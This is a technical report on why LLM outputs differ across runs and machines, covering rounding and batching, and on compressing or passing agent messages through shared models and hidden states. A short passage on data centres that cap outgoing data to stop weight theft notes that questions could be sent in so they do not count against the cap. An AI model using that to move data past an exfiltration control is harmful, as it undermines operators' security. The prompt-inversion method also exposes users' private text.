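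The 9.15 figure amounts to fewer than three problems, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point under BF16, even though its text diverged on more than 90 percent of the problems. Most of those differences must have left the final answer unchanged or cancelled out in the total. But a receiver that needed the exact text would have failed on nearly every problem.

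With FP32, only 2.2 percent of the MATH500 problems diverged. FP32 makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely reverse the ranking of two tokens, though it doesn't fix the order of addition as batch-invariant kernels do. But it roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of the problems diverged with it.

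### Near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how close the top two logits have to be before batching can change which token is chosen. They compared 32,640 next-token choices that a small Qwen model in FP16 made alone with the same choices made in a batch of 32. The top token changed 62 times, and each time the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Only about 4 percent of all the choices were that close.

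The shifts are larger in coarser number formats. BF16 has three fewer bits of precision than FP16, and its shifts were exactly $2^3 = 8$ times larger. On a second GPU, the same number of choices produced 45 flips in FP16, 320 in BF16 and none in FP32.

A tester can easily miss the problem. In one BF16 experiment with sequences of 384 tokens, batching changed the gap in about 54 percent of choices in batches of 8 or 16, but in none in batches of 32. With sequences of 512 tokens, it changed nothing at any of the three batch sizes, so someone who tested only that length would conclude that the model was deterministic.

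Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then tried to train a model to have fewer near-ties, a method called margin regularisation. They added a penalty to the usual training loss $L_{CE}$, which rewards correct predictions:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; m - (z_1 - z_2)\right)$$

$z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two highest logits, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $m$ is the target gap. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches $m$. They set $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of the shifts they measured, to allow for the top logit falling by that amount while the runner-up rises by the same amount. This margin is more cautious than necessary, because they had measured shifts in the gap itself, but it gave the best trade-off in most of the models they tried.

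They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Flips fell from 197 to 128, and the share of answers that diverged between running alone and running in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. Accuracy fell from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer flips. The remaining flips had the same median gap as before, 0.125, because training does not change how the hardware rounds. The model became no more stable on programming problems, which it had not trained on. They trained only models with about half a billion parameters or fewer, so we don't know how well the method would work on larger ones. Even if it worked well, it would reduce the number of failures in exact prediction but not eliminate them.

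### How small risks add up

If each token has an independent probability $p$ of flipping, two runs of $n$ tokens match completely with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

Even with a flip chance of only 0.0001 per token, the probability that 10,000 tokens all match is about 0.37. The last row of the table uses the flip rate from the GSM8K test after ordinary fine-tuning, which was 197 flips in about 30,500 tokens.

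| Flip chance per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0065 | 0.52 | 0.0015 | practically 0 |

Flips are not spread evenly. None of the Feynman answers diverged in the first 102 tokens, and then eight diverged at the same word. Still, the formula fits the GSM8K results well. There were 197 flips across 256 answers, or 0.77 per answer. If the flips were independent, about 54 percent of answers would diverge, and the measured figure was 53.8 percent. After margin training there were 0.5 flips per answer, which predicts that 39 percent would diverge, and 38.1 percent did.

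### Temperatures close to zero

Even without rounding errors, a program that samples at a low temperature sometimes picks the runner-up. The formula for softmax gives the odds of the runner-up against the top token:

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} = e^{-\text{gap}/T}$$

At a temperature of 0.1, a logit gap of 1 gives the runner-up odds of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, against the top token. With a gap of 0.01, the odds are $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, so the program picks the runner-up almost half the time. Lowering those odds to 1 in 10,000 would require a temperature of about 0.001. If the two logits are exactly equal, the two tokens are equally likely at any temperature above zero.

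Lowering the temperature makes sampling less random, but it also makes the probabilities more sensitive to rounding. If rounding changes the gap between two tokens' logits by $\delta$, their odds change by a factor of $e^{\delta/T}$. For a shift of 0.0625, the smallest that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in BF16, the factor is 1.06 at temperature 1, 1.9 at temperature 0.1 and more than 500 at temperature 0.01. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, where a tiny shift can change a token's probability from zero to one.

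### Deterministic serving in 2026

Software for deterministic serving has improved quickly. According to *Vosti* (2026), the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang both now have modes with batch-invariant kernels, and DeepSeek built such kernels into the training software for DeepSeek-V4. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang's mode, compared with 61.5 percent in the first demonstration. The mode also lets users give each request its own seed, so sampled output can be repeatable too.

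Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, report a much smaller slowdown. They found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the differences arise when the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent holds constant the few values that control the switch. On the two models they tested, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

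Another approach keeps the standard kernels and controls the batch. *CoRun* (2026) notes that most of the fast kernels in its software give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape, so it uses padding and scheduling to keep the shape fixed. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and layout of the batch.

A server can also generate quickly and check afterwards. LLM-42 checks its tokens against a slower deterministic calculation and rolls back if they differ. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need determinism, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). MarginGate checks only when the top two logits are close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that on Llama-3.1-8B it had to check about 19 percent of steps to make whole answers repeatable.

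These results mostly concern changes in the batch, but a server can vary in other ways. *Vosti* defines a deterministic system as one that produces bitwise identical logits whenever the model, configuration, prompt and sampler state are the same. Its experiments varied how the server split up a long prompt, whether it reused cached work, and whether it processed tokens in parallel or one at a time. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang both produced some mismatched logits, so neither fully met the definition, though mismatches this small would usually leave the top token unchanged.

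*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider of a hosted model may also replace it without changing its name. OpenAI gives developers a fingerprint of the system that answered, which helps them notice such changes.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that identical output is the wrong goal for most uses, because a single fixed answer hides how uncertain the model was. The yes/no example showed that this is a fair objection to judging a model by one greedy answer, but an agent that has to reproduce a particular text still needs identical output.

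### Changes outside the model

An agent's input can change between two runs of the same task, and then even a deterministic server may give a different output. Hydari and Iqbal note that a web page or database may have new contents, a search may retrieve other documents, or a tool may time out and make the program try something else. Many agents also have the current time in their context. If A runs a task with "09:14" in its context and B reruns it with "09:15", they are no longer identical agents.

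The order in which messages or search results arrive can also change the output. Suppose B gets one message from A and another from a third agent, C. If A's message arrives first in one run and C's arrives first in the next, B's context has the same sentences in a different order, and the model may respond differently. The same can happen when an agent starts two searches at once and its program adds each result as it arrives.

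Fixed seeds and better kernels can't prevent any of this. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the complete context and the result of every tool call, then feeding those saved results back to the agent in the second run. That works for an engineer investigating an earlier failure, but B can't do it because it doesn't have A's records.

### Reading a message and recomputing it

How much these rounding differences matter depends on what the receiver does with the message. If rounding makes A write "slipped" instead of "moved", the change happens before A sends the message, so B still receives the words A wrote. This does no harm if B only reads them, just as it did no harm when A sampled its wording.

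A flip can still affect what B learns if it leads A to investigate something else or leave out the date. B then gets a less useful message but does not misread it. A reader needs what Joshi and colleagues call semantic stability, which means that outputs keep the same meaning when their wording varies. They cite studies in which models' final answers were often much more stable than their full texts.

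An agent that recomputes the sender's output needs much closer agreement between runs. If B tests Thursday and Friday by generating a message for each and looking for an exact match with A's message, one flipped token can make the rest of B's text differ from A's. B may then find no match, even though one of its two guesses was right.

B can avoid part of this problem by checking each token of A's message instead of generating its own message. After a flip, B continues from A's token, so the error doesn't spread. But if B rejects a context whenever one token fails the check, it will sometimes reject the right context. At the flip rate in the GSM8K test, this would happen with about 23 percent of 40-token messages. B also normally checks the whole message in one parallel pass, whereas A generated it one token at a time. *Vosti* tested this difference, among others, so B can't assume that a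 deterministic mode gives it exactly A's logits.

B could allow for rounding by accepting any token whose logit was close to the highest. In the GSM8K test after ordinary fine-tuning, every flip occurred at a gap of 0.5 or less, so a tolerance slightly above that would have been enough. But B would then miss the finest distinctions that recomputing could reveal, which are also the ones that rounding can erase. If "moved" is slightly more likely in the Thursday context and "slipped" is slightly more likely in the Friday context, B can no longer use the verb to tell them apart.

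Small differences in arithmetic can have large effects when a receiver recomputes, as happens in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own answers. One program generates the answers, and a second, the trainer, recalculates the probability of each token to adjust the weights. Both use the same weights and the trainer has the exact text, but their arithmetic differs slightly, so the probabilities don't quite match. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the model's scores collapsed partway through training when the trainer didn't correct for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the trainer corrected for it or when both programs calculated identical probabilities. Xin and colleagues also found that a training run stayed stable with identical probabilities and collapsed with the standard software.

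The trainer needed the probabilities to agree even though it already had every word of the text. A program that decompresses a text with a shared model has to recover the words from the model's probabilities, so a mismatch can make it reconstruct the wrong text.

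## Rebuilding a text exactly from a shared model

If the sender and receiver have the same model, the sender can leave out whatever the model predicts and transmit only the rest. The receiver can then rebuild the text exactly, so the transmission is lossless for the text, but not for the private state that produced it.

### Arithmetic coding

The usual method is arithmetic coding, which turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. As *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) explains, the sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment for each possible token, each as wide as the model's probability for that token. The sender keeps the segment for the text's next token, adds that token to the context, and divides the kept segment using the model's new probabilities. After the last token, any number in the remaining segment identifies the whole text. At each step,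 the receiver makes the same division and writes down the token whose segment contains the number.

Wang and Fritz (2024), in *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors*, illustrate the method with two symbols, A with a probability of 0.8 and B with 0.2. (These letters are symbols here, not agents.) To encode "AB", the sender narrows the interval twice:

| Symbol to encode | Segment for A | Segment for B | Sender keeps |
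|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 |
| B | 0 to 0.64 | 0.64 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.80 |

The sender can transmit any number from 0.64 up to 0.8, such as 0.795. The receiver writes A because 0.795 is below 0.8, then B because it is above 0.64. The receiver also needs an end marker or a length to know when to stop.

The final segment is 0.16 wide, which is 0.8 × 0.2, the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Halving the width of a segment takes one more binary digit to pinpoint it, so the number of bits is approximately

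$$\log_2\frac{1}{q_1} + \log_2\frac{1}{q_2} + \dots + \log_2\frac{1}{q_n}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token number $i$ after reading the tokens before it. The entire text needs at most about two bits more than this. A token with a probability of 0.99 costs 0.014 bits, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10. If the model considers the five weekdays equally likely after "The release has moved to", the word "Thursday" costs 2.3 bits.

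To get the expected length, we average this sum over the texts that people actually send. If those texts follow a distribution $P$ and the model's probabilities are $Q$, the average is the cross-entropy:

$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 Q(x) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy, which no lossless method can beat on average. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits per symbol caused by wrong predictions. If A occurs 80 percent of the time, as the model predicts, the average is 0.72 bits per symbol. If A and B are equally common, the average rises to 1.32 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit per symbol used by writing 0 for A and 1 for B.

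Cross-entropy is the minimum average number of bits needed to encode a text using a model's predictions. Developers also train language models to minimise it, so *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats learning to predict text and learning to compress it as equivalent. In practice, arithmetic coding adds almost nothing to this minimum. In *LLMZip* (2023), LLaMA had a cross-entropy of 0.7093 bits per character on two million tokens of a benchmark text, and arithmetic coding compressed the text to 0.7101 bits per character.

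The sending agent must also encode the message with probabilities that the receiver can compute, so the encoding can't use any context that the receiver lacks. An agent that has read the release file would write its message with the file in its context, then run the model again on the shared context alone to encode the message. The number of bits needed for the date therefore depends on how uncertain the receiver is about it.

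### How much the model saves

The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives a ratio of about 0.33 on most text for gzip, a common program that shortens repeated strings. For arithmetic coding with a language model, it gives about 0.1 on text like the model's training data, such as Wikipedia. The 0.1 figure comes from *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), whose experiments included Llama 2 and Chinchilla. Its Wikipedia text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a March 2006 English Wikipedia file.

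The ratio varies with the text. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, measured 0.078 on part of the same Wikipedia file with an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 model. They measured 0.061 on Jane Austen's *Emma*, which the model may well have seen in training, and 0.102 on Voltaire's *Candide* in French. Gzip's ratios on these texts were 0.46 to 0.49.

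The compression ratio also depends on how the original size is measured. Rinberg and colleagues report a ratio of 0.176 for Mistral-7B on enwik9, and they attribute the difference from earlier results to the choice of model and the set-up. But they divide the compressed size by about 15 bits per token, the number of bits needed to identify a token in Mistral's vocabulary without any prediction. A token of English usually takes up about twice that in a file. Adler and Tang divide by file size and got 0.087 for a Mistral model of the same size on similar text, so the choice of measure probably explains most of the difference.

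A model that matches the text more closely compresses it further. Rinberg and colleagues sorted a collection of chatbot conversations by topic and trained a small add-on to Mistral's weights for each of ten topics. The add-on for the right topic lowered the average compression ratio from 0.18 to 0.09, while add-ons for the wrong topics lowered it to 0.13. The sender and receiver need the same add-on.

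Compressing text this way takes a lot of computation. Both sides have to store the model and calculate probabilities for every token, and the receiver can't start on a token until it has decoded the one before. Rebuilding a message therefore takes about as much work as generating it. That is hardly worthwhile for ordinary messages between agents, where a few hundred bytes are easy to send. It makes more sense when few bits can be sent. Rinberg and colleagues consider data centres that limit outgoing data so that nobody can steal a model's weights. Compressing the legitimate text heavily allows a stricter limit.

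### When the two sides compute different probabilities

Suppose the receiver computes 0.79 for A instead of 0.8. Its first boundary is then at 0.79, so 0.795 falls in the segment for B, and the receiver reads the first symbol as B. A language model would then predict every later symbol with the wrong first symbol in its context.

The sender happened to choose 0.795, but most numbers between 0.64 and 0.80 would have decoded correctly despite this mismatch, and short texts often do. Longer texts are more likely to fail because the segments get narrower with every symbol while the receiver's boundaries stay displaced. If the sender encodes eight As and a B and sends the midpoint of the final segment, the receiver still decodes it correctly. With nine As and a B, the midpoint is about 0.1208, but the receiver's segment for nine As ends at 0.1199, so it reads the ninth symbol as B.

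Two machines often compute slightly different logits from the same weights and text. Rinberg and colleagues point out that many earlier compression experiments missed this problem because they compressed and decompressed on a single machine. Adler and Tang ran the same LLaMA model on two Apple laptops with different chips. They compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short pieces of *Emma* on one and tried to decompress them on the other. With standard arithmetic coding, none of the 150 files decompressed correctly.

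The files usually started with one or two correct tokens and then went completely wrong. An article about a Russian film called *Crush* turned into what looked like advertising for crushing machinery. The wrong text can look like something a model would write because decoding picks the token whose segment contains a number, which is also how a program samples from a model. After the first wrong token, the remaining bits act as random numbers, and the receiver samples a new text. The receiver therefore can't use fluency to detect an error and needs a checksum, a short number computed from the original text.

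Arithmetic coding is more fragile than greedy decoding because it uses the exact probabilities, so it can fail even when both machines agree on the top token every time.

### Agreeing on a rounded probability

Adler and Tang's solution, PMATIC (Probability Matching Interval Coding), makes both sides round their probabilities to a common value. It assumes that no logit differs by more than some small $\varepsilon$ between the two machines. Adler and Tang prove that the probability of any yes/no fact about the next token then differs by at most $\varepsilon/2$, even after earlier facts have narrowed the choice. The tolerance, $\delta$, must be at least $\varepsilon/2$.

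PMATIC first gives each token a fixed binary name, which takes 17 bits for LLaMA 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. It then encodes the name one bit at a time. For each bit, it does the following:

1. Both sides compute the probability that the bit is 1, given the text so far and the earlier bits of the name.
2. The range from 0 to 1 is split into equal bins of width $2r$. If the sender's probability is at least $\delta$ from the nearest boundary between bins, the receiver's must be in the same bin. The sender transmits a helper bit of 0, and both sides use the centre of the bin.
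3. If the sender's probability is closer to a boundary than that, the receiver's could be on the other side. The sender transmits a helper bit of 1, and both sides use the boundary itself.

Both sides code the helper bits with a fixed probability, $\delta/r$ for a 1, so no mismatch can affect them. The bin width $r$ must be greater than $2\delta$ for the receiver to know which boundary the sender means. If the mismatch stays within the bound $\delta$, both sides always use the same probability, and the receiver recovers the text exactly.

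With $\delta = 0.01$ and $r = 0.125$, there are four bins. In the example with A and B, 0.8 and 0.79 are both in the bin from 0.75 to 1, so the sender and receiver both use 0.875. If the sender had computed 0.755 and the receiver 0.745, the helper bit would be 1 and both would use 0.75.

The helper bits and the rounding both increase the number of bits needed. When 0.8 is rounded to 0.875, the average rises from 0.72 to 0.87 bits per symbol, including the helper bits. Wider bins put fewer probabilities near a boundary, so the helper bits take up less space, but the rounding is coarser. Adler and Tang choose $r$ to balance these two effects, which gives a loss per bit on the order of $\sqrt{\delta \log(1/\delta)}$.

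For a real vocabulary the loss adds up, because every token has 17 bits to encode. At $\delta = 0.01$, even a bit that the model is sure of costs about 0.19 bits after rounding and another 0.12 for its helper bit. A token that the model predicts with near certainty therefore costs about 5.3 bits, when standard arithmetic coding would need almost none. The measured ratios for LLaMA 3.1 reflect this:

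| Method | Wikipedia file | Separate Wikipedia articles | *Emma* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard arithmetic coding | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.061 |
| PMATIC, δ = 0.00001 | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| PMATIC, δ = 0.001 | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.110 |
| PMATIC, δ = 0.01 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.211 |
| gzip | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.485 |

In the test with two laptops, decoding failed on every file at a tolerance of 0.001 and worked on every file at 0.01. Reliable decoding made the compressed files about three times as large, though they were still about half the size of gzip's. Some of this increase is avoidable, because at a tolerance of 0.01 PMATIC encodes helper bits as though 8 percent of them were 1, when the measured share was about 1 percent. A more accurate figure would reduce the space the helper bits take up by roughly 40 percent.

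The guarantee holds only when logit differences stay within the bound. A tolerance of 0.01 covers differences of up to 0.02, which was enough for most but not all tokens in Adler and Tang's sample. A larger difference doesn't always cause an error, which may be why they still recovered every file intact. Differences on servers could be harder to cover. The smallest shift that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in BF16 was 0.0625 in the gap between two logits, so at least one of the logits must have moved by more than 0.03. Kernels that give identical results on both sides would avoid the problem.

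Rinberg and colleagues instead tried restarting the interval at regular points in the text so that small numerical errors can't build up. They say this method needs more work. The receiver still uses the tokens from earlier blocks as context, so a wrong token can cause errors in later blocks even after a restart.

### A code that tolerates larger differences

Hu and Tang (2026), in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, encode each token separately instead of using arithmetic coding. Their scheme is closer to Huffman coding, which gives common symbols short codes. They assume that the two machines' probabilities for any token differ by less than a factor of $c$.

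The sender first sends a rough range for the probability of the right token, such as "more than 1/8" or "between 1/64 and 1/8". It then lists every other token that could fall in that range on the receiver's machine, allowing for the mismatch. It sends just enough of the right token's binary name to distinguish that token from the others on the list, plus one bit to mark the end. The receiver widens the range by a factor of $c$ in each direction and looks for the token with the matching name. Hu and Tang prove that the receiver always finds the right token if the assumption holds.

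This scheme can handle far larger mismatches than PMATIC. In Hu and Tang's experiments with LLaMA 3.1, only the receiving side used GPUs, and many tokens' probabilities differed by about a factor of two. With $c$ at 10/3 or 5, the scheme recovered more than 90 percent of the Wikipedia articles. Hu and Tang report the compression ratio as original size over compressed size. They got 4.95 and 4.57, or about 0.20 and 0.22 in the measure used above. Accuracy was slightly lower when they allowed for even larger mismatches, and they have no explanation for this.

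These ratios are close to PMATIC's 0.209 on Wikipedia articles, but the samples differ, since gzip averaged about 0.57 on Hu and Tang's articles and 0.476 on Adler and Tang's. The main weakness of encoding each token separately is that even a predictable token takes at least one whole bit. About 15 percent of the codes were two bits long, and the average was 7.1 bits per token.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

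Rinberg and colleagues also propose a protocol that does not try to reproduce the exact text. The receiver has a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The sender has its own copy of Haiku and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Both sides have the same problem to solve.

The receiver's Haiku writes a solution and ten yes/no questions about it, for instance whether it has interpreted a phrase correctly. The sender runs the same computation on its own copy of Haiku, so it knows the questions without receiving them. Opus answers them, and the sender transmits only the ten answers, one bit each. The receiver's Haiku then revises its solution. This is a practical use of recomputing another agent's output, with the small model shared by both sides.

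The main measure is the percentage of problems Haiku got right after receiving the ten bits, out of those it had failed and Opus had solved. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as the share of the capability gap that ten bits recover. It was 23 to 72 percent on the benchmarks they class as easier (the first five in the table) and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. As a control, they had Haiku answer its own questions.

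| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
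| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The 72 percent figure is based on only 12 problems. More importantly, across all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 118 with Opus's answers and 107 with its own answers in the control, where no information passed between the models. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra round of checking or from a second attempt, since a problem counted as one Haiku could not solve after a single failed run. In 31 percent of the recoveries, Opus had answered yes to every question.

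It is also unclear whether Opus had the benchmark's correct answer in these tests or worked from its own solution, because Rinberg and colleagues say both in different places. They also ran a version in which Opus had only its own solution and a judge could stop the questioning early. On a wider set of problems, including ones Opus had failed, the average recovery was 22.0 percent with Opus's answers and 21.9 percent in the control.

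Better questions would help, because Haiku sometimes checked every step of a solution that was wrong from the start, and on programming tasks it sometimes asked about style when the program had a bug. When Opus wrote the questions as well, recovery rose to 51.5 percent on the Python tasks and 13.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. But a receiver that has only Haiku can't regenerate Opus's questions, so the sender would have to transmit them too.

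The protocol also needs both copies of Haiku to produce the same questions. If one question differs, the receiver may apply an answer to the wrong question. Sending the questions is one way to avoid this. Rinberg and colleagues used PMATIC with a small Qwen model to compress 90 transcripts of such exchanges to an average of about 720 bits each. That is still short, but it is 72 times the ten bits the protocol needs when the questions match. If a data centre limits only outgoing data, a receiver outside it could send its questions in as ordinary text without counting towards the limit.

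Ten bits is 0.0006 to 0.0037 times the size of a full Opus response, and Rinberg and colleagues compare this with a ratio of about 0.1 for arithmetic coding. However, arithmetic coding with matching probabilities gives the receiver every word the sender wrote, while the question protocol gives it a revised version of its own solution, which was still wrong on most of these problems.

A method between the two shortens the text before compressing it. Rinberg and colleagues asked Opus to rewrite its AIME solutions as briefly as possible, then compressed the rewrites with Mistral-7B. This reduced the compressed size from 0.073 to 0.039 times the original size. The receiver can recover the rewrite exactly, but not the original wording.

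If only the final answer matters, the sender can often transmit it directly. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten bits can encode any of them. The question protocol, also using ten bits, recovered 6.9 percent of the AIME problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, while sending Opus's answers would have recovered them all.

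## Passing internal states instead of text

The methods so far make a message as short as possible. An agent can also send numbers that its model has computed, such as a hidden state, which take up far more space than text. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored in 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 4,000 tokens.

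Some of that capacity holds information that text discards. The last layer's hidden state determines the probability of every possible next token, while the text contains only the token that the program picked. In the yes/no example, greedy decoding produced "yes" after either report, so B learned nothing from the answer. The hidden states behind the two answers differ, so B would get the full bit if it could read them.

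But a vector can only give B information that B doesn't already have. If B knows everything in A's context except which of seven dates the file gives, A can only be in one of seven states, so any vector A sends conveys at most $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, make a much larger claim for hidden states, calculating that one hidden state in Qwen3-8B can be worth 377 tokens of text. They treat each hidden state as a combination of 4,096 features, each present, absent or present with the opposite sign, and count all $3^{4096}$ combinations as possible messages. However, their system computes each new hidden state from the earlier ones without random choice, so each prompt leads to only one sequence of hidden states. A copy of the model could recompute the whole sequence from a 200-token prompt, however long the sequence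 is.

### Different prompts give different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a hidden state does in theory identify the whole prompt behind it. Let $r(s;\theta_T)$ be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, where $\theta_T$ are the weights after $T$ steps of training. Then, with probability one,

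$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

Mathematicians call such a one-to-one function injective. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each position uses only itself and earlier positions, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and that training takes a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component of the model must also be real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near each point.

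Real-analytic functions are useful here because they are either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw from a density lands in such a set with probability zero. For example, a polynomial in one variable that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so a number drawn at random from an interval is almost surely not one of them.

The proof uses the fact that, for any two different prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights. It is therefore enough to find one set of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding straight through to the end. If they differ earlier, the weights can make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Randomly chosen initial weights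 therefore give the two prompts different hidden states with probability one. Because there are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, the same is true of all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training doesn't move the weights to a point where two prompts collide, meaning that they produce the same vector. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but, outside a set of measure zero, can't flatten it. The distribution of the weights therefore still has a density after training, and collisions still have probability zero.

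They also looked for collisions in GPT-2, Gemma 3 and four other models by comparing all 5 billion pairs of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text and program code. No pair came closer than their threshold of $10^{-6}$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. In a harder test, they added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for a small Gemma model, again with no collisions.

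### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, that rebuilds a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs the model on one candidate token after another until it finds the one that produces that state. It then keeps that token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. Rebuilding a prompt of $T$ tokens takes at most $T|V|$ trials, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. In practice, SipIt needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

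On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, SipIt recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts and tried only about 270 of the model's 128,000 tokens at each position.

If A sent B these hidden states for its whole context, B could rebuild the release file word for word, including the date. This would satisfy the second and third premises, because different contexts lead to different messages and B can recover the context from the message. But A could achieve the same by forwarding the file as text. For a 1,000-token file, the text takes about 17,000 bits, while the hidden states of one layer take 65.5 million.

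A would also reveal everything else in its context. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a system that stores or sends hidden states is handling the user's exact words and should follow the data-protection rules that apply to text.

The theorem applies even to the last vector alone, but SipIt needs the vectors at all positions. In principle, one could recover a prompt from a single vector by trying every prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

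### Where the theorem stops

The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most $2^{65,536}$ possible values. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that, so some prompts must share a vector. The stored weights also come from a finite set of values, which has measure zero, so the theorem's "probability one" guarantee does not strictly apply to a model on a real computer.

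This doesn't make collisions likely in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they stored the weights in 4 or 8 bits. A bigger problem is that the same prompt can give slightly different vectors on a busy server, as we saw with greedy decoding. SipIt still recovers the right token if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Larger errors could make it return the wrong one.

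The theorem also doesn't extend to the text a model writes. A can write "I've checked the file" whichever date the file gives, even though its hidden states differ.

### Sending a single vector

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) send B one hidden state from A. The two agents each process a different prompt up to layer 26. The program then replaces B's vector at the last position with A's, and B continues from there. It can instead add or average the two vectors. The method needs no training, and A doesn't generate any text.

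They tested two copies of a model, A and B, with greedy decoding, which is close to the case this report started from. In the Countries game, A reads a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and B must say which country Alice is in. In Tip Sheets, A reads news about three companies and B must choose one to invest in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What B receives | Countries, 3B model | Tip Sheets, 3B model | Countries, 8B model | Tip Sheets, 8B model |
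|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 38.6 | 2 | 54.3 |
| A message that A writes | 69 | 74.3 | 77 | 85.7 |
| A's vector, averaged with B's | 36 | 80.0 | 70 | 92.9 |
| A's vector in place of B's | 78 | 90.0 | 83 | 95.7 |
| A's full prompt | 84 | 100 | 86 | 100 |

Replacing B's vector did better than A's written messages in all four columns and needed much less computation. But the last row, in which one model reads both prompts, is essentially what B would score if A forwarded its prompt unchanged, which is also communication by text. A's messages scored lower because of what A wrote, since a text message can easily hold one sentence about Alice.

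The margins are also less certain than Ramesh and Li's confidence intervals of less than a point suggest, because they used only 100 questions for Countries and 70 for Tip Sheets. With 100 questions, the usual margin of error for a score of 69 percent is about 9 points either way. They also chose layer 26 after trying all pairs of layers up to 30 on the same two games, which may have raised the scores a little.

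Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) later got very different results in *KVComm*, when they tried the method on their own version of Countries with the same two Llama models. On a scale from 0 to 1, replacing the vector scored 0.00 with the larger model and 0.01 with the smaller one.

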